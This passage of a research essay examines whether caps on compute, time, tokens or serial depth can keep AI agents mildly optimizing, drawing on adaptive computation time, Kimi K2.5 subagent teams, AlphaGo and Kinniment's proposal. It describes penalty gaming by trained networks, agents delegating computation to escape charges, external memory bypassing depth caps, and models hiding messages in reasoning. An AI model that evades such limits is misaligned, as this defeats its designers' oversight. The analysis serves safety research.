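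Raising the charge per round doesn't restore the mild behavior. At 0.90 per round, the player still prints all 1,000 tickets, because doing so leaves a profit of about 0.10. At 1 per round, the player doesn't play at all. No charge in between makes the player settle for a ticket of 0.8. A penalty meant to keep an agent mild therefore has to grow with the number of plans the agent examines, and a penalty on elapsed time doesn't do this if the agent can examine more plans at once.

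The penalty also has to be proportional to the stakes. If the prize were 1,000 times as large and a ticket still cost 0.02, the player would keep buying tickets until one was in the top 0.6%, instead of the top 20%. Kinniment leaves open how a designer should set the penalty.

### Penalties that charge for steps

Kinniment thinks of the charge as applying to "compute", and gives adaptive computation time as a straightforward way to implement it. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced this method, which lets a recurrent network update its internal state several times before it moves on to the next item. The network learns when to stop. Without a charge, it would naturally keep updating for as long as possible to avoid mistakes, so training minimizes

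prediction error + τ × number of updates,

where τ is the price of an update. (The full formula also adds a remainder between 0 and 1 for each item, so that training can adjust the stopping point smoothly.)

This penalty applies to each round, so an update adds the same amount whether the network has 128 units, as in one of Graves's tests, or 128,000. The penalty did limit total work in those tests, because each network's size was fixed.

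In that test, the networks had to decide whether a list of 64 numbers contained an odd number of 1s. Networks that made only one update were wrong almost 40% of the time. Networks that used adaptive computation time with a time penalty of 0.03 or less had an average error rate below 5%. Graves speculated that higher penalties led the networks to process larger chunks of the list in each update. If so, the penalty encouraged parallel work, just as a charge per round gives the ticket player a reason to run every machine.

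Graves also tried penalizing the average number of updates, weighted by the probability of stopping at each one. The networks learned to avoid the penalty by giving the first update nearly all of the probability. They then kept running and made the last update's results so large that they dominated the output. For example, if the first update has a probability of 98% and the tenth has 2%, the penalty is based on 1.18 updates, although the network carries out ten.

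Later work also penalized successive steps. *PonderNet* (2021) changed how the network learns when to stop. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) applied a similar penalty to latent chain of thought and found that it could still shorten the reasoning enough to reduce accuracy, despite an adjustment designed to prevent this.

For ordinary language models, the usual penalty is on the length of a reply. In the simple version that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 minus a small amount per token, and a wrong answer gets 0. Within a single chain, the number of tokens tracks both depth and work, so the penalty applies to both. But an operator can still sample a thousand replies from a model that learned to write short ones.

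Some recent systems can split their reasoning into parallel threads and then continue from the combined results. Their designers want faster answers, so they often charge only for the longest chain. In Lian and colleagues' training method, a correct answer earns 1 plus a bonus of

0.5 × (1 − tokens in the longest chain / total tokens), up to a maximum of 0.2.

Suppose the longest chain has 8,000 tokens out of a total of 10,000, which gives a bonus of 0.1. If the model adds 6,000 useless tokens in parallel threads, without lengthening the longest chain, the bonus rises to its maximum of 0.2. Further padding earns nothing more, but the formula doesn't discourage it. Rewarding parallel work makes sense in the setting Lian and colleagues had in mind, where processors are plentiful and time is short. But it would not help a designer keep an agent mild, because it would reward the extra computation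 the designer wants to limit.

*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides a penalty for elapsed time among the parts of a system according to the longest chain of dependent steps that runs through each part. If that chain takes one second of a 100-second run, the part receives 1% of the full penalty, however many processors it uses.

*Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much parallel threads can achieve when the longest chain is limited. It compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on the AIME 2024 problems. Both could write parallel threads, but one had extra training that rewarded it for dividing problems into parts. The extra training raised accuracy from 16.8% to 34.7% when the longest chain was limited to 2,048 tokens, but only from 70.2% to 75.7% when the limit was 24,576 tokens. Some of the improvement may come from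 the model getting better at mathematics generally, but the much larger gain under the tighter limit suggests that parallel work matters most when time is short.

When existing models worked on hard questions in a single chain, most of the steps that could have run in parallel were alternative attempts at the same problem, not separate parts of one solution. For DeepSeek-V4, the share was 65.5% on a set of very difficult questions. Much of a long chain can therefore consist of trial and error, which more processors could complete in less time.

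### AlphaGo at two seconds per move

The clearest measurements of what processors add under a fixed time limit come from the board game Go. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, described AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional player on a full-sized board without a handicap. To choose a move, it simulated many possible continuations of the game and used neural networks to judge them. Silver and colleagues ran it on different numbers of graphics chips, always with at most two seconds per move:

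| Graphics chips | Rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2181 |
| 2 | 2738 |
| 4 | 2850 |
| 8 | 2890 |
| 64 | 2937 |
| 112 | 3079 |
| 176 | 3140 |
| 280 | 3168 |

The ratings use the Elo system, in which a player rated 230 points higher than an opponent wins about 79% of the time. The European champion, Fan Hui, was rated 2908 on the same scale. AlphaGo was far weaker than Fan Hui with one chip, about equal with eight, and clearly stronger with 176. The larger versions also had more ordinary processors, up to 1,920 compared with 48 in the versions with eight chips or fewer.

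The gains shrank as the number of chips grew. Going from one chip to two added 557 points, while going from eight to 280 added 278. The version with 64 chips won only 52% of its games against the one with eight, which could easily be chance. One likely reason for the shrinking gains is that AlphaGo uses the results of earlier simulations to decide which continuations to explore next. When hundreds of simulations run at once, many start before those results are available.

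More simulations can still greatly improve play. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), a reconstruction of AlphaGo's successor, found that doubling the number of simulations per move raised its final model's rating by about 200 points.

A cap on total work would have distinguished between these versions of AlphaGo, because two seconds on 280 chips is 560 chip-seconds, while two seconds on one chip is two. But programs improve, so the same cap soon allows stronger play. Okun reported from the 2017 Future of Go summit in China that the version that played Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, used a tenth of the computation of its predecessor and ran on a single machine.

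### What different budgets cap

Researchers often treat money, time and tokens as interchangeable measures of the resources an agent uses. When METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, plots performance against resource use, it generally measures resource use in money but says that readers can also interpret it as time or tokens. This is reasonable for a graph, but the unit chosen for a limit on an agent determines what the agent can still do.

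| Budget | What it caps | What loosens the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Depth only | Faster chips allow more depth; extra processors allow more work |
| Tokens per reply | Both within one reply, neither across replies | Asking for more replies |
| Total tokens | Both, for a given model | A larger or deeper model; computation by other programs |
| Operations | Both, but depth only loosely | Better algorithms |
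| Processor-seconds | Both, but depth only loosely | Faster processors |
| Money | Both, but depth only loosely | Falling prices; free or idle machines |

Operators can enforce a limit on tokens per reply by cutting off the model's reasoning, a technique that *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) calls budget forcing. This limits the length of each reply, but the model can continue its reasoning indefinitely if it can read its previous replies. The operator can also increase the total work by requesting many replies at once, without making any single reply longer.

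An agent can spend its whole budget of operations, processor-seconds or money on one long chain of serial steps. With a budget of 560 chip-seconds, AlphaGo could run on 280 chips for two seconds or on one chip for more than nine minutes. A designer who wants to limit depth more tightly would also need to cap the number of serial steps.

### What the meter counts

Any of these budgets can fail if the agent gets other machines to do computation that the budget doesn't count. An agent with a budget of 10,000 tokens could use a few hundred to start a program that tests a billion designs. It could also hand the work to other agents.

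Existing measurements already leave out some computation. Yang and colleagues note that few comparisons of reasoning methods count the calls that check or choose between answers toward the same compute budget as the calls that write them. When those calls are left out, the total for a best-of-n system doesn't include the computation it uses to select an answer.

*Timely Machine* (2026) explains that a time limit is equivalent to a token limit when a model only reasons in text, but not when it has to wait for tools. A ten-minute wait for a simulation counts toward the time limit but uses no tokens, even if the simulation runs on a thousand machines.

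A reader of Kinniment's post objected that an agent penalized for its own thinking could build a copy of itself without the penalty. Kinniment agrees that this is a serious difficulty. The penalty would have to cover any computation the agent delegates, but not all the thinking people will do in future, and it is hard to write a rule that separates the two. Another reader suggested penalizing the use of negentropy, roughly the usable energy and order that physical processes consume, instead of computation time. That would cover computation on any machine, but the agent would still need a way to tell what part of the world's consumption it had caused.

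Kinniment replied that even a poor measure might make an agent somewhat less likely to evade it. Before the agent has delegated anything, it is still penalized for its own thinking, so it has a reason to accept the first plan that is good enough. If most good-enough plans don't evade the penalty, the agent will probably choose a plan that doesn't.

In the ticket machine example, suppose one plan in 1,000 evades the charge and scores 1, while the others score uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An agent that takes the first plan scoring above 0.8 has about a 0.5% chance of taking one that evades the charge. An agent that examines 10,000 plans and takes the best will almost certainly take one that does.

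This protection depends on evasion not being too valuable. Kinniment expects that plans for delegating computation would often score extremely well. Suppose the agent knew that one plan in 1,000 evaded the charge and scored more than about 21. Each new plan would then be worth more than the 0.02 charged for it, so the agent would keep searching until it found one that evaded the charge, whatever else it had found.

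The risk also accumulates. If the chance of evasion is 0.5% per decision, the chance of at least one evasion is about 39% after 100 decisions and more than 99% after 1,000. An agent that escapes the charge completely no longer has a reason to be mild. Even a partial escape reduces the charge for thinking, so the agent searches harder at the next decision and is more likely to find a better way to escape. Kinniment warns that this could cause sudden, hard-to-predict changes in behavior. She doesn't expect a straightforward version of her proposal to work in real agents, although she is weakly to moderately positive about the general approach.

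## Teams of agents working within a fixed time

Many AI systems of 2026 routinely delegate work to save time, not only to escape a budget. A coordinator splits a task into parts and starts a subagent for each part. Each subagent is a language model with its own instructions and working memory. The subagents work at the same time and then report back. Researchers usually measure both the total work and the serial depth of these systems in steps, where a step is one use of a tool, such as a web search.

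### How Kimi K2.5 learned to delegate

The best-documented example is Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot says on the Kimi website that the model can direct up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls on one task, and finish up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) adds that the next version, K2.6, raised these limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Zhang treats all these numbers as the company's claims, not as independently reproduced results.

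Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes training the coordinator with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Moonshot kept the subagents fixed during this training. It is hard to know which subagents to reward, because you can't tell how well each one did from whether the final answer is correct.

The coordinator's reward had three parts:

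λ₁ × (reward for starting subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the result).

Moonshot added the first part because coordinators tended to fall back on doing everything themselves, which it calls serial collapse. But a coordinator could then earn points by starting lots of subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards completed subtasks. Trivial subtasks would still earn both rewards, so Moonshot reduced their weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero over the course of training, leaving only the reward for the quality of the result.

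The training tasks also favored delegation. Many required searching so many independent sources that a single agent could hardly finish within its step limit. The coordinator received no instruction to work in parallel.

### Counting only the slowest subagent

The limit on each attempt counted what Moonshot calls critical steps. It divides a run into stages. In each stage the coordinator acts, either by using a tool itself or by starting a group of subagents, and then waits for the whole group to finish. The measure is

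critical steps = sum over all stages of (coordinator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent).

Suppose the coordinator takes 5 steps and starts 20 subagents on the last one, and each subagent then takes 15 steps. The team takes 5 + 15 = 20 critical steps, but 5 + 20 × 15 = 305 steps in total. The table shows how these two numbers change with the number of subagents and how evenly the work is divided among them.

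| Arrangement | Critical steps | Total steps | Total ÷ critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 305 | 305 | 1 |
| 20 subagents, 15 steps each | 20 | 305 | 15.3 |
| 40 subagents, each task done twice | 20 | 605 | 30.3 |
| 100 subagents, 15 steps each | 20 | 1,505 | 75.3 |
| 20 subagents, one of which needs 60 steps | 65 | 350 | 5.4 |

Like any time budget, a limit on critical steps does not cap total work, which depends on the number of subagents. Moonshot notes that extra subagents bring little benefit under this measure unless they shorten the longest branch. But they also add no critical steps, and they can search more sources in the same time.

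Moonshot's own tests had limits of this kind. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, the coordinator could take at most 15 steps and each subagent at most 100. This limited a run to 15 × (1 + 100) = 1,515 critical steps, but each additional subagent could add up to 100 steps to the total work.

### What Moonshot measured

The time savings were measured on WideSearch, a test in which agents collect many facts from the web into a table. Moonshot compared how long a single agent and a team took to reach a given score. As the target score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to over 7 times a fixed baseline, while the team's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times the same baseline. The team was 3 to 4.5 times as fast, with the largest advantage at the 70% target. The technical report describes this as a saving in execution time,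 whereas the website describes a reduction in critical steps that translates into time. Neither description accounts for the total number of tokens the team used.

Teams also raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 60.6% with one agent to 78.4%, and the WideSearch score from 72.7% to 79.0%. However, much of the BrowseComp gain may have little to do with parallel work. A long search fills up a single agent's working memory, and the single agent reached 74.9% when Moonshot let it discard its accumulated history each time this happened. Subagents avoid the problem because each has its own memory and passes only its findings to the coordinator. The team still scored 3.5 points higher than the single agent that discarded its history, and needed far fewer critical steps.

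### A higher speedup can mean more work

In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured critical steps and total tokens for several models on BrowseComp. They define speedup as total steps divided by critical steps, which is the parallelism W/D of the team's run. The last row shows the Ling model after their own training.

| Model | Accuracy without subagents | Accuracy with subagents | Critical steps | Speedup | Tokens per question |
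|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 63.2% | 72.3% | 159 | 1.67 | 277,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.4% | 75.3% | 266 | 1.39 | 350,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 71.2% | 294 | 1.44 | 402,000 |
| Ling-3-Flash | 59.0% | 58.0% | 251 | 1.69 | 331,000 |
| Ling-3-Flash, trained | 66.5% | 73.5% | 244 | 1.71 | 337,000 |

These speedups are small. Even the highest, 1.71, means more than half of all steps were on the critical path. The token counts cover only the runs with subagents, so they don't show how many more tokens a team uses than a single agent.

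Wu and colleagues warn that redundant subagents inflate the speedup. In the earlier example, doing every task twice raises the speedup from 15.3 to 30.3, though the team finishes no sooner and finds little or nothing new. A high speedup also doesn't guarantee a better result. The untrained Ling model had the second-highest speedup in the table, but delegation lowered its accuracy by a point.

The same problem appeared in training. Wu and colleagues started from a version of Ling that had already learned to delegate from examples, and compared three ways of training it further. One trained only the coordinator and kept the subagents fixed, as Moonshot did. Under this method, the speedup rose from 1.35 to 1.42, but the critical path grew from 403 steps to 422, and accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.4%. Multiplying the path by the speedup suggests that the speedup rose because the team did more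 work in total, about 600 steps instead of about 545.

Wu and colleagues' preferred method trained the coordinator and the subagents together. A separate model labeled each subagent's report as helpful, harmful or neutral, so that training could avoid penalizing helpful reports when the team failed or reinforcing harmful ones when it succeeded. The team's reward depended only on whether its final answer was correct, with no bonus for saving steps, tokens or time. The method cut the critical path to 244 steps and raised the speedup to 1.71, which implies about 420 steps in total. Accuracy was 73.5%, only a point above the starting version, so the saving in steps is the clearer result. Wu and colleagues think more reliable reports may have led to fewer follow-up searches, but they did not test this directly.

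### More subagents at once

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as coordinators on 400 tasks of eight kinds, from downloading files to writing survey articles. The coordinators couldn't use tools themselves and had to choose subagents from a fixed pool of six models.

For each coordinator, Gao and colleagues measured the average number of subagents running at once, which they call the parallelism rate. They also measured the parallelism gain, which is the combined duration of all model and tool calls divided by the time the task took. Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate, but Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gain despite a moderate rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had a larger gain than Kimi while running slightly fewer subagents at once. A coordinator can keep many subagents busy and still lose time by waiting unnecessarily or repeating work.

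The parallelism gain has the same weakness as Wu and colleagues' speedup. It compares a team with a single worker making exactly the same calls, so unnecessary calls can also increase it.

Kimi K2.5's training didn't make it a strong coordinator in this test, where it averaged 32.8 and ranked ninth of the ten models. GPT-5.4 led with 50.5. Skill at running one kind of team may not carry over to another, and the test's rules differed from those of Moonshot's system, which lets the coordinator use tools and supplies subagents based on Kimi itself.

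Gao and colleagues report costs in dollars instead of tokens. Higher costs were generally associated with better results on mathematics and file downloads, but not on most of the other tasks. They also compared a team coordinated by Claude Haiku 4.5 with Haiku working alone on the same budget, revising its answer until the budget ran out. On writing long texts, an ordinary single agent scored 26.2, the single agent with the larger budget scored 31.3, and the team scored 40.5. The team also did better on two of the other three tasks in this comparison. However, the team could also use five other models, so part of its advantage may have come from the models' different strengths.

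Another comparison suggests that dividing a task can help even when the parts don't run at the same time. With GPT-5.4 as coordinator, a system that ran its subagents one after another scored 38.6 on collecting facts from the web, while the parallel team scored 38.7. On finding the causes of software failures, the sequential system scored 10.7 and the parallel team 10.0. The parallel team did better on the other two tasks, by about 13 and 5 points. The two systems also differed in other ways, so these gaps aren't necessarily due to timing.

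### What limits the gain

One slow subagent can delay the whole team. In the earlier example, a single subagent that needs 60 steps instead of 15 raises total work by about 15% but more than triples the critical path. Larger teams are more likely to have a slow subagent. If each subagent has a 5% chance of getting stuck, the chance that at least one does is 64% in a team of 20 and over 99% in a team of 100. A coordinator can give up on the slow ones, but it then loses whatever they would have found.

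Subagents that can't see each other's findings may also repeat the same searches. Even after Wu and colleagues' training, their judge rated only 32% of subagent reports as helpful and 10% as harmful. The rest were neutral, a category that includes duplicated work and unsuccessful searches.

The team then has to combine its results. A language-model judge in the SwarmBench tests consistently gave coordinators lower marks for combining results than for dividing up the task or assigning the parts. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, studied the resources this stage uses. They ran eight agents independently and in parallel on the same question, so the time depended on the slowest agent, and tried several ways of merging their work. Together, the eight complete records were too long for a model to read at once.

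| Method of combining eight runs | Added cost | Average score with GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Read only the final answers | 3.7% | 42.6 |
| Summarize every record, then read the summaries | 41% | 41.2 |
| Look up selected passages in the records | 5.7% | 47.9 |

The costs are averages over all the tests. A single run with the same model scored 30.0. Summarizing was the most expensive method and could lose important details. On difficult medical questions, answers based on summaries scored 7.4, compared with 8.7 for a single run and 28.0 for answers based on looking up selected passages. Combining results need not cost much compared with producing them, but a poor method can lose most of what the agents found.

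Dependence between the parts of a task is harder to overcome. In SwarmBench's treasure hunt, several subagents can explore a hidden map at once, but they must find a chest's key before they can open it, and open it before they can carry it back to base. The best model, GPT-5.4, recovered only 10% of the treasure's value on average. The order of the steps is probably not the only reason, since the coordinator also has to keep changing its plans as subagents reveal the map.

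### A team that shared its results

When one agent's progress depends on another's, the agents have to exchange results before they finish. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*, tested this on a physics problem. In certain very thin materials, electrons can form an unusual collective state that heat easily disturbs. The energy needed to disturb it is called the gap. The agents had to increase the gap in two theoretical models by adjusting up to 756 numbers. A separate program calculated the gap for each proposal and checked that the state was the right kind.

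All the agents were copies of Claude Opus 5.5. They worked in teams of 5, 18 or 48, without a coordinator or assigned roles, and posted ideas and results on a shared message board. Two isolated agents ran alongside each team with the same task, tools and individual quota, but without access to the board. Every run had a 48-hour deadline.

| | Best team | Six isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| First model | gap increased 10.8 times | 1.1 to 3.2 times |
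| Second model | gap increased 16.3 times | 3.6, 7.5 and 11.5 times; three found no valid improvement |

The best designs also increased the gap by factors of 11.5 and 15.8 on a test case that Zhang and colleagues had excluded from the search.

The 18-agent team's work on the first model shows how sharing helped. One agent increased the gap by a factor of 1.3 by changing the strength of the electron waves. A second also changed their phase, the position of their peaks and troughs, and raised the factor to 2.4. A third combined pieces found by six agents to reach 2.9, then raised it to 8.1 and finally to almost 10.6. Large gains required changing strength and phase together, which the team did in 45% of its proposals and the isolated agents did in fewer than 1%.

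The team also tried more search strategies, 38 in the first two hours compared with 6 for the two isolated agents combined. That is about two per team member and three per isolated agent, so the team's variety came from its size. Its advantage came from both total work, because many agents searched at once, and serial depth, because they repeatedly built on one another's results.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a larger token budget doesn't explain the result, because each team member used fewer tokens than an isolated agent. But the team as a whole may have used more. If each member of an 18-agent team used half as many tokens as an isolated agent, the team would use nine times as many as that agent in the same 48 hours. A stricter test would give the isolated agents the team's entire token budget, either for more separate attempts or for one much longer run.

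## Which quantity limits optimization: the arguments

The 18-agent physics team gained both from searching widely and from building on its own results, so its success doesn't show which of these a designer would have to restrict to keep such a team mild. Some arguments favor capping serial depth, some favor capping total work, and some suggest that neither cap means much without the other or without knowing the task.

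### The case for capping depth

A cap on serial depth alone would keep an agent mild if three things were true:

1. Very good plans come only from long chains of reasoning, in which each step needs the one before.
2. Extra processors can't replace those chains at a price anyone could pay.
3. The cap covers every serial step the agent can make use of.

A cap on opaque serial depth would at least be practical, because Sheffield and colleagues can work out their version of it before training starts, from a model's design, training plan and intended use. Depth has grown slowly in recent years among open-weight models. Sheffield and colleagues expect this to continue unless developers switch to designs that reason without text.

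The claim about extra processors has the best support. If NC is smaller than P, no polynomial number of processors can solve every case of a P-complete problem in a few steps. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) gives the extreme example of avoiding the long serial process of training a model by testing every possible setting of its parameters at once. With 10 trillion parameters that can each be only 0 or 1, there are 2^(10 trillion) settings. Light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure large enough to store them all.

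But the theorems are about solving every case of a problem, including the hardest. An agent choosing a plan needs only one that scores well, and it can favor plans whose results are easy to predict. A burglar, for example, can choose a plan that doesn't depend on where a thousand colliding billiard balls will end up. Rivest had to construct the time-lock puzzle carefully to get a problem with no known shortcut, and most everyday problems aren't guaranteed to lack shortcuts.

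Very good plans also probably don't always need long chains of reasoning. Guessing a password takes almost no serial depth. Many agents can share the work of looking for security flaws in a large program, because an agent reading one part of the code seldom has to wait for an agent reading another. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI system that found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted repairs for them. Each flaw could have given an ordinary user administrator privileges.

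Human judgment is often shallow too. A neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second, so someone who recognizes a friend in half a second has used a chain of perhaps a hundred firings. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on AI risk, estimates that simulating a neuron's decision to fire shouldn't take a chain of much more than a thousand transistor switches. Recognizing the friend would then take around 100,000 switches in a row, which a modern chip could complete in a few microseconds if it had enough circuits working in parallel. A depth cap that allows an agent to do anything useful would probably allow this kind of judgment as well.

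### Serial steps from outside the agent

The weakest of the three claims is that the cap covers every serial step. An agent that acts, observes the result and acts again can use its surroundings to add serial steps that the cap doesn't cover.

Suppose a shop has a pricing agent that is allowed only a very short computation each evening and has no memory of its own. It reads the sales record and moves each price slightly in whichever direction has been raising profits. After a year it has taken 365 steps, each depending on the one before. The price tags and the sales record served as its memory. The agent couldn't compute how customers would react to a new price, so the customers supplied that part of the computation by reacting.

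An agent needs only notes to get around a cap on serial steps per decision. If it is allowed 10,000 steps per decision and starts each one by reading what it wrote at the end of the last, it can build a chain of 10 million serial steps over a thousand decisions.

Opaque serial depth doesn't measure these longer chains, and its inventors didn't intend it to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues restart the count at every readable step, and Sheffield and colleagues do so even if ordinary later training has made the text hard to follow. The whole chain, including the text, can therefore be very long even when opaque serial depth is low.

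Capping the number of actions would limit serial steps in the environment. A deadline would too, since waiting for customers or chemical reactions takes time. But the deadline would have to be short compared with the fastest process the agent can reach, which may be another computer.

### The case for capping total work

The argument for capping total work is that examining a plan takes operations, so an agent with fewer operations examines fewer plans and selects less strongly.

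When an agent draws plans independently from a fixed pool, total computation limits how strongly it can optimize. If each plan takes a billion operations to produce and score, 10^15 operations are enough for a million plans, or about 20 bits of optimization, whether the agent has one processor or a million. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* takes a similar view of thinking in general, and recommends comparing AI systems and people by computation per second rather than clock speed. It roughly estimates that all people together perform about 8 × 10^24 operations per second. If AI systems performed many times more, that would be a good reason to call their thinking faster in an important sense, even if no single chain of thought ran any faster.

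However, an agent doesn't have to examine complete plans one at a time. Suppose it has to put 1,000 parcels in order of weight, using a balance that compares two at a time. There are about 10^2567 possible orders and only one is right, so finding it counts as roughly 8,530 bits. A standard method, which sorts small groups and then merges them, needs at most 8,977 weighings. Drawing 8,977 random orders and keeping the best would give only about 13 bits. Unlike random drawing, merging uses each result to decide which parcels to compare next.

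A weaker version of the argument still holds despite this example. If an agent starts with no idea which outcome is best, and learns only from yes-or-no answers, then q answers can lead it to at most 2^q different outcomes, so it can gain at most about q bits on average. This limit is loose, since a million answers could give up to a million bits instead of 20.

Even that limit assumes that the agent starts out ignorant. If someone did the search earlier and stored the result, finding an excellent plan may take a single lookup. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a large store. An employee can react as quickly as any individual would, because the company worked out its procedures and incentives months or years before. The weights of a trained model also store the results of an earlier search, and a budget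 for running the model doesn't include the work of training it.

Stored search can also defeat a cap on depth. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a shallow model trained on the outputs of a deeper one might pick up abilities it couldn't have learned alone, such as hiding messages in ordinary-looking reasoning.

A fixed work budget also limits an agent less over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of at least three per year. After five years at that rate, an agent with the same budget could do what takes at least 243 times as many operations today.

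An agent can also use a small computation to start a large one elsewhere, and large computations are getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing costs fall by a factor of four or more per year when hardware improvements are included. At a factor of four, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

Even if the agent starts no computation elsewhere, it is hard to separate the computation it uses to choose a plan from the computation it uses to carry the plan out, as Kinniment points out in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*. A designer has to allow enough for both. If the agent finds a plan that takes little computation to carry out, such as a table of stored answers in place of a working compiler, it can use the remaining computation to search further.

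### A million minds for a minute

A million identical minds that each think for one minute do the same total work as a single mind of the same kind that thinks for a million minutes, or nearly two years without a break. But the single mind has a million times the serial depth. Which does better depends on the task.

**Guessing a password.** A password of five lowercase letters has about 11.9 million possibilities. Each mind can try one per second. The crowd divides up the list and finishes within 12 seconds, while the lone mind may need four and a half months. Both are certain to succeed, and both achieve 23.5 bits with the same total work. A limit on total work would therefore affect both equally, whereas a one-minute deadline would stop only the lone mind.

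A proof has 100,000 lines, and each line takes a minute to check against the earlier lines it relies on. If the whole proof is already written out, the crowd of a million minds can check every line in its one minute, because a mind can tell whether line 5,000 follows from line 4,999 without knowing whether line 4,999 is true. The lone mind needs about ten weeks. If nobody has written the proof out, and each line takes a minute to work out from the one before, the crowd gets only one line in its minute, however many minds it has. The lone mind still finishes in about ten weeks. A reader who wants to understand the proof, not just check it, also has to read most of the lines in order.

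Suppose the task is to design a machine with ten parts, each with 1,000 possible settings. Testing one combination takes a minute, and a test shows that a part's setting is right only if all the earlier parts are already right. The crowd has only one minute, which is enough to test every combination of the first two parts. The lone mind tests one part after another and finishes in about a week.

| Arrangement | Time | Mind-minutes used | Parts set correctly | Bits |
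|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 minds | 1 minute | 1,000,000 | 2 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 minds | 5 minutes | 5,000,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 minds | 10 minutes | 10,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 mind | about a week | 10,000 | 10 | 100 |

A designer could stop any group of up to a million minds from finishing this machine by allowing less than five minutes. A billion minds could finish it in four minutes. The designer could instead allow fewer than 10,000 mind-minutes, which would stop every arrangement in the table. But that budget still allows a lone mind to set nine parts, and it is far too small for tasks that need a lot of harmless routine work.

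Real design work is mixed in this way. Trammell considers a robot factory whose owners want it to produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. A sufficiently accurate simulation of the production line would let them run many of the tests at once. The serial depth a task requires therefore depends partly on the tools available.

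These examples support the view that the best achievable result depends on total work, serial depth and the task together. Even defining depth requires a limit on circuit size, to exclude giant lookup tables, so Sheffield and colleagues measure depth only for circuits of up to 10^26 gates.

The drawback of this view is that it gives a designer less guidance. Someone building a general-purpose agent doesn't know in advance which tasks it will face, so no single pair of limits will be right for all of them. Work and depth also don't measure how well the agent searches. A crowd that tests the first two parts of the machine at random, without dividing up the combinations among its members, will repeat many tests and find the right pair only about 63% of the time.

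### Fast minds and large groups

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar contrast in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many fields. Bostrom expected speed to help most with long series of steps that must be done in order, and groups to do best on problems whose parts can be solved and checked separately. He thought there might be no definite ranking of the two.

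*Superintelligence 5*, which discusses this chapter of the book, argues for ranking speed first. A group has to divide up the task and spend effort communicating, and each member is slower than a single fast mind, so a fast mind of comparable power should do at least as well at any task. This is correct for computation, because one processor can do the jobs of many in turn, but a long chain of steps can't always be divided among many processors. With the same total work, a single mind can therefore match anything a group achieves if there is no deadline.

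A single mind may not use this advantage in practice. One objection discussed in the notes is that a group brings more varied knowledge and approaches. According to the notes, a fast mind could also try different approaches at different times, but current language models often don't. In tests by Wen and colleagues, a model given 128,000 tokens did better when it divided them among eight separate chains than when it wrote one long chain.

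Readers of those notes also disagreed about how much a group gains by growing. One had compared lists of major advances in science and technology and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists had probably grown by about the same factor, so the total would have hardly changed. The reader blamed poor organization, saying that scientists can't keep up with one another's results. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. A physicist who worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said each experiment had to be much harder than the last. Historical counts like these fit both explanations, so they are weak evidence that adding minds is useless.

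The question matters because the number of AI systems could grow enormously. Genewein and colleagues describe large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes to systems more capable than big human organizations. They estimate that better chips, more spending and better algorithms together increase available computation about tenfold each year. After a decade at this rate, every AI system running today could have more copies than there are people.

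Bostrom added that any form of superintelligence could eventually build the other forms. If so, a cap on serial depth would hold only until a group of slower systems built or rented a faster one.

### Research that needs serial time

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has made the strongest claims for serial time, though about human researchers rather than AI agents. In 2022 he imagined that solving AI alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years no matter how many people work on them, so the whole job takes at least 25 years. If powerful AI is 26 years away, work that completes all 900 years of divisible research but brings powerful AI forward by two years does more harm than good, because it leaves only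 24 years for the 25-year pieces.

Soares thought that many people can share the work of studying how existing AI systems behave, but that theoretical work is hard to divide because it can depend on finding the right concepts. Sometimes a new generation of researchers has to grow up with one set of ideas before anyone can see how to replace it. He gave Einstein's theory of general relativity as an example of work that needs years of one person's uninterrupted thought.

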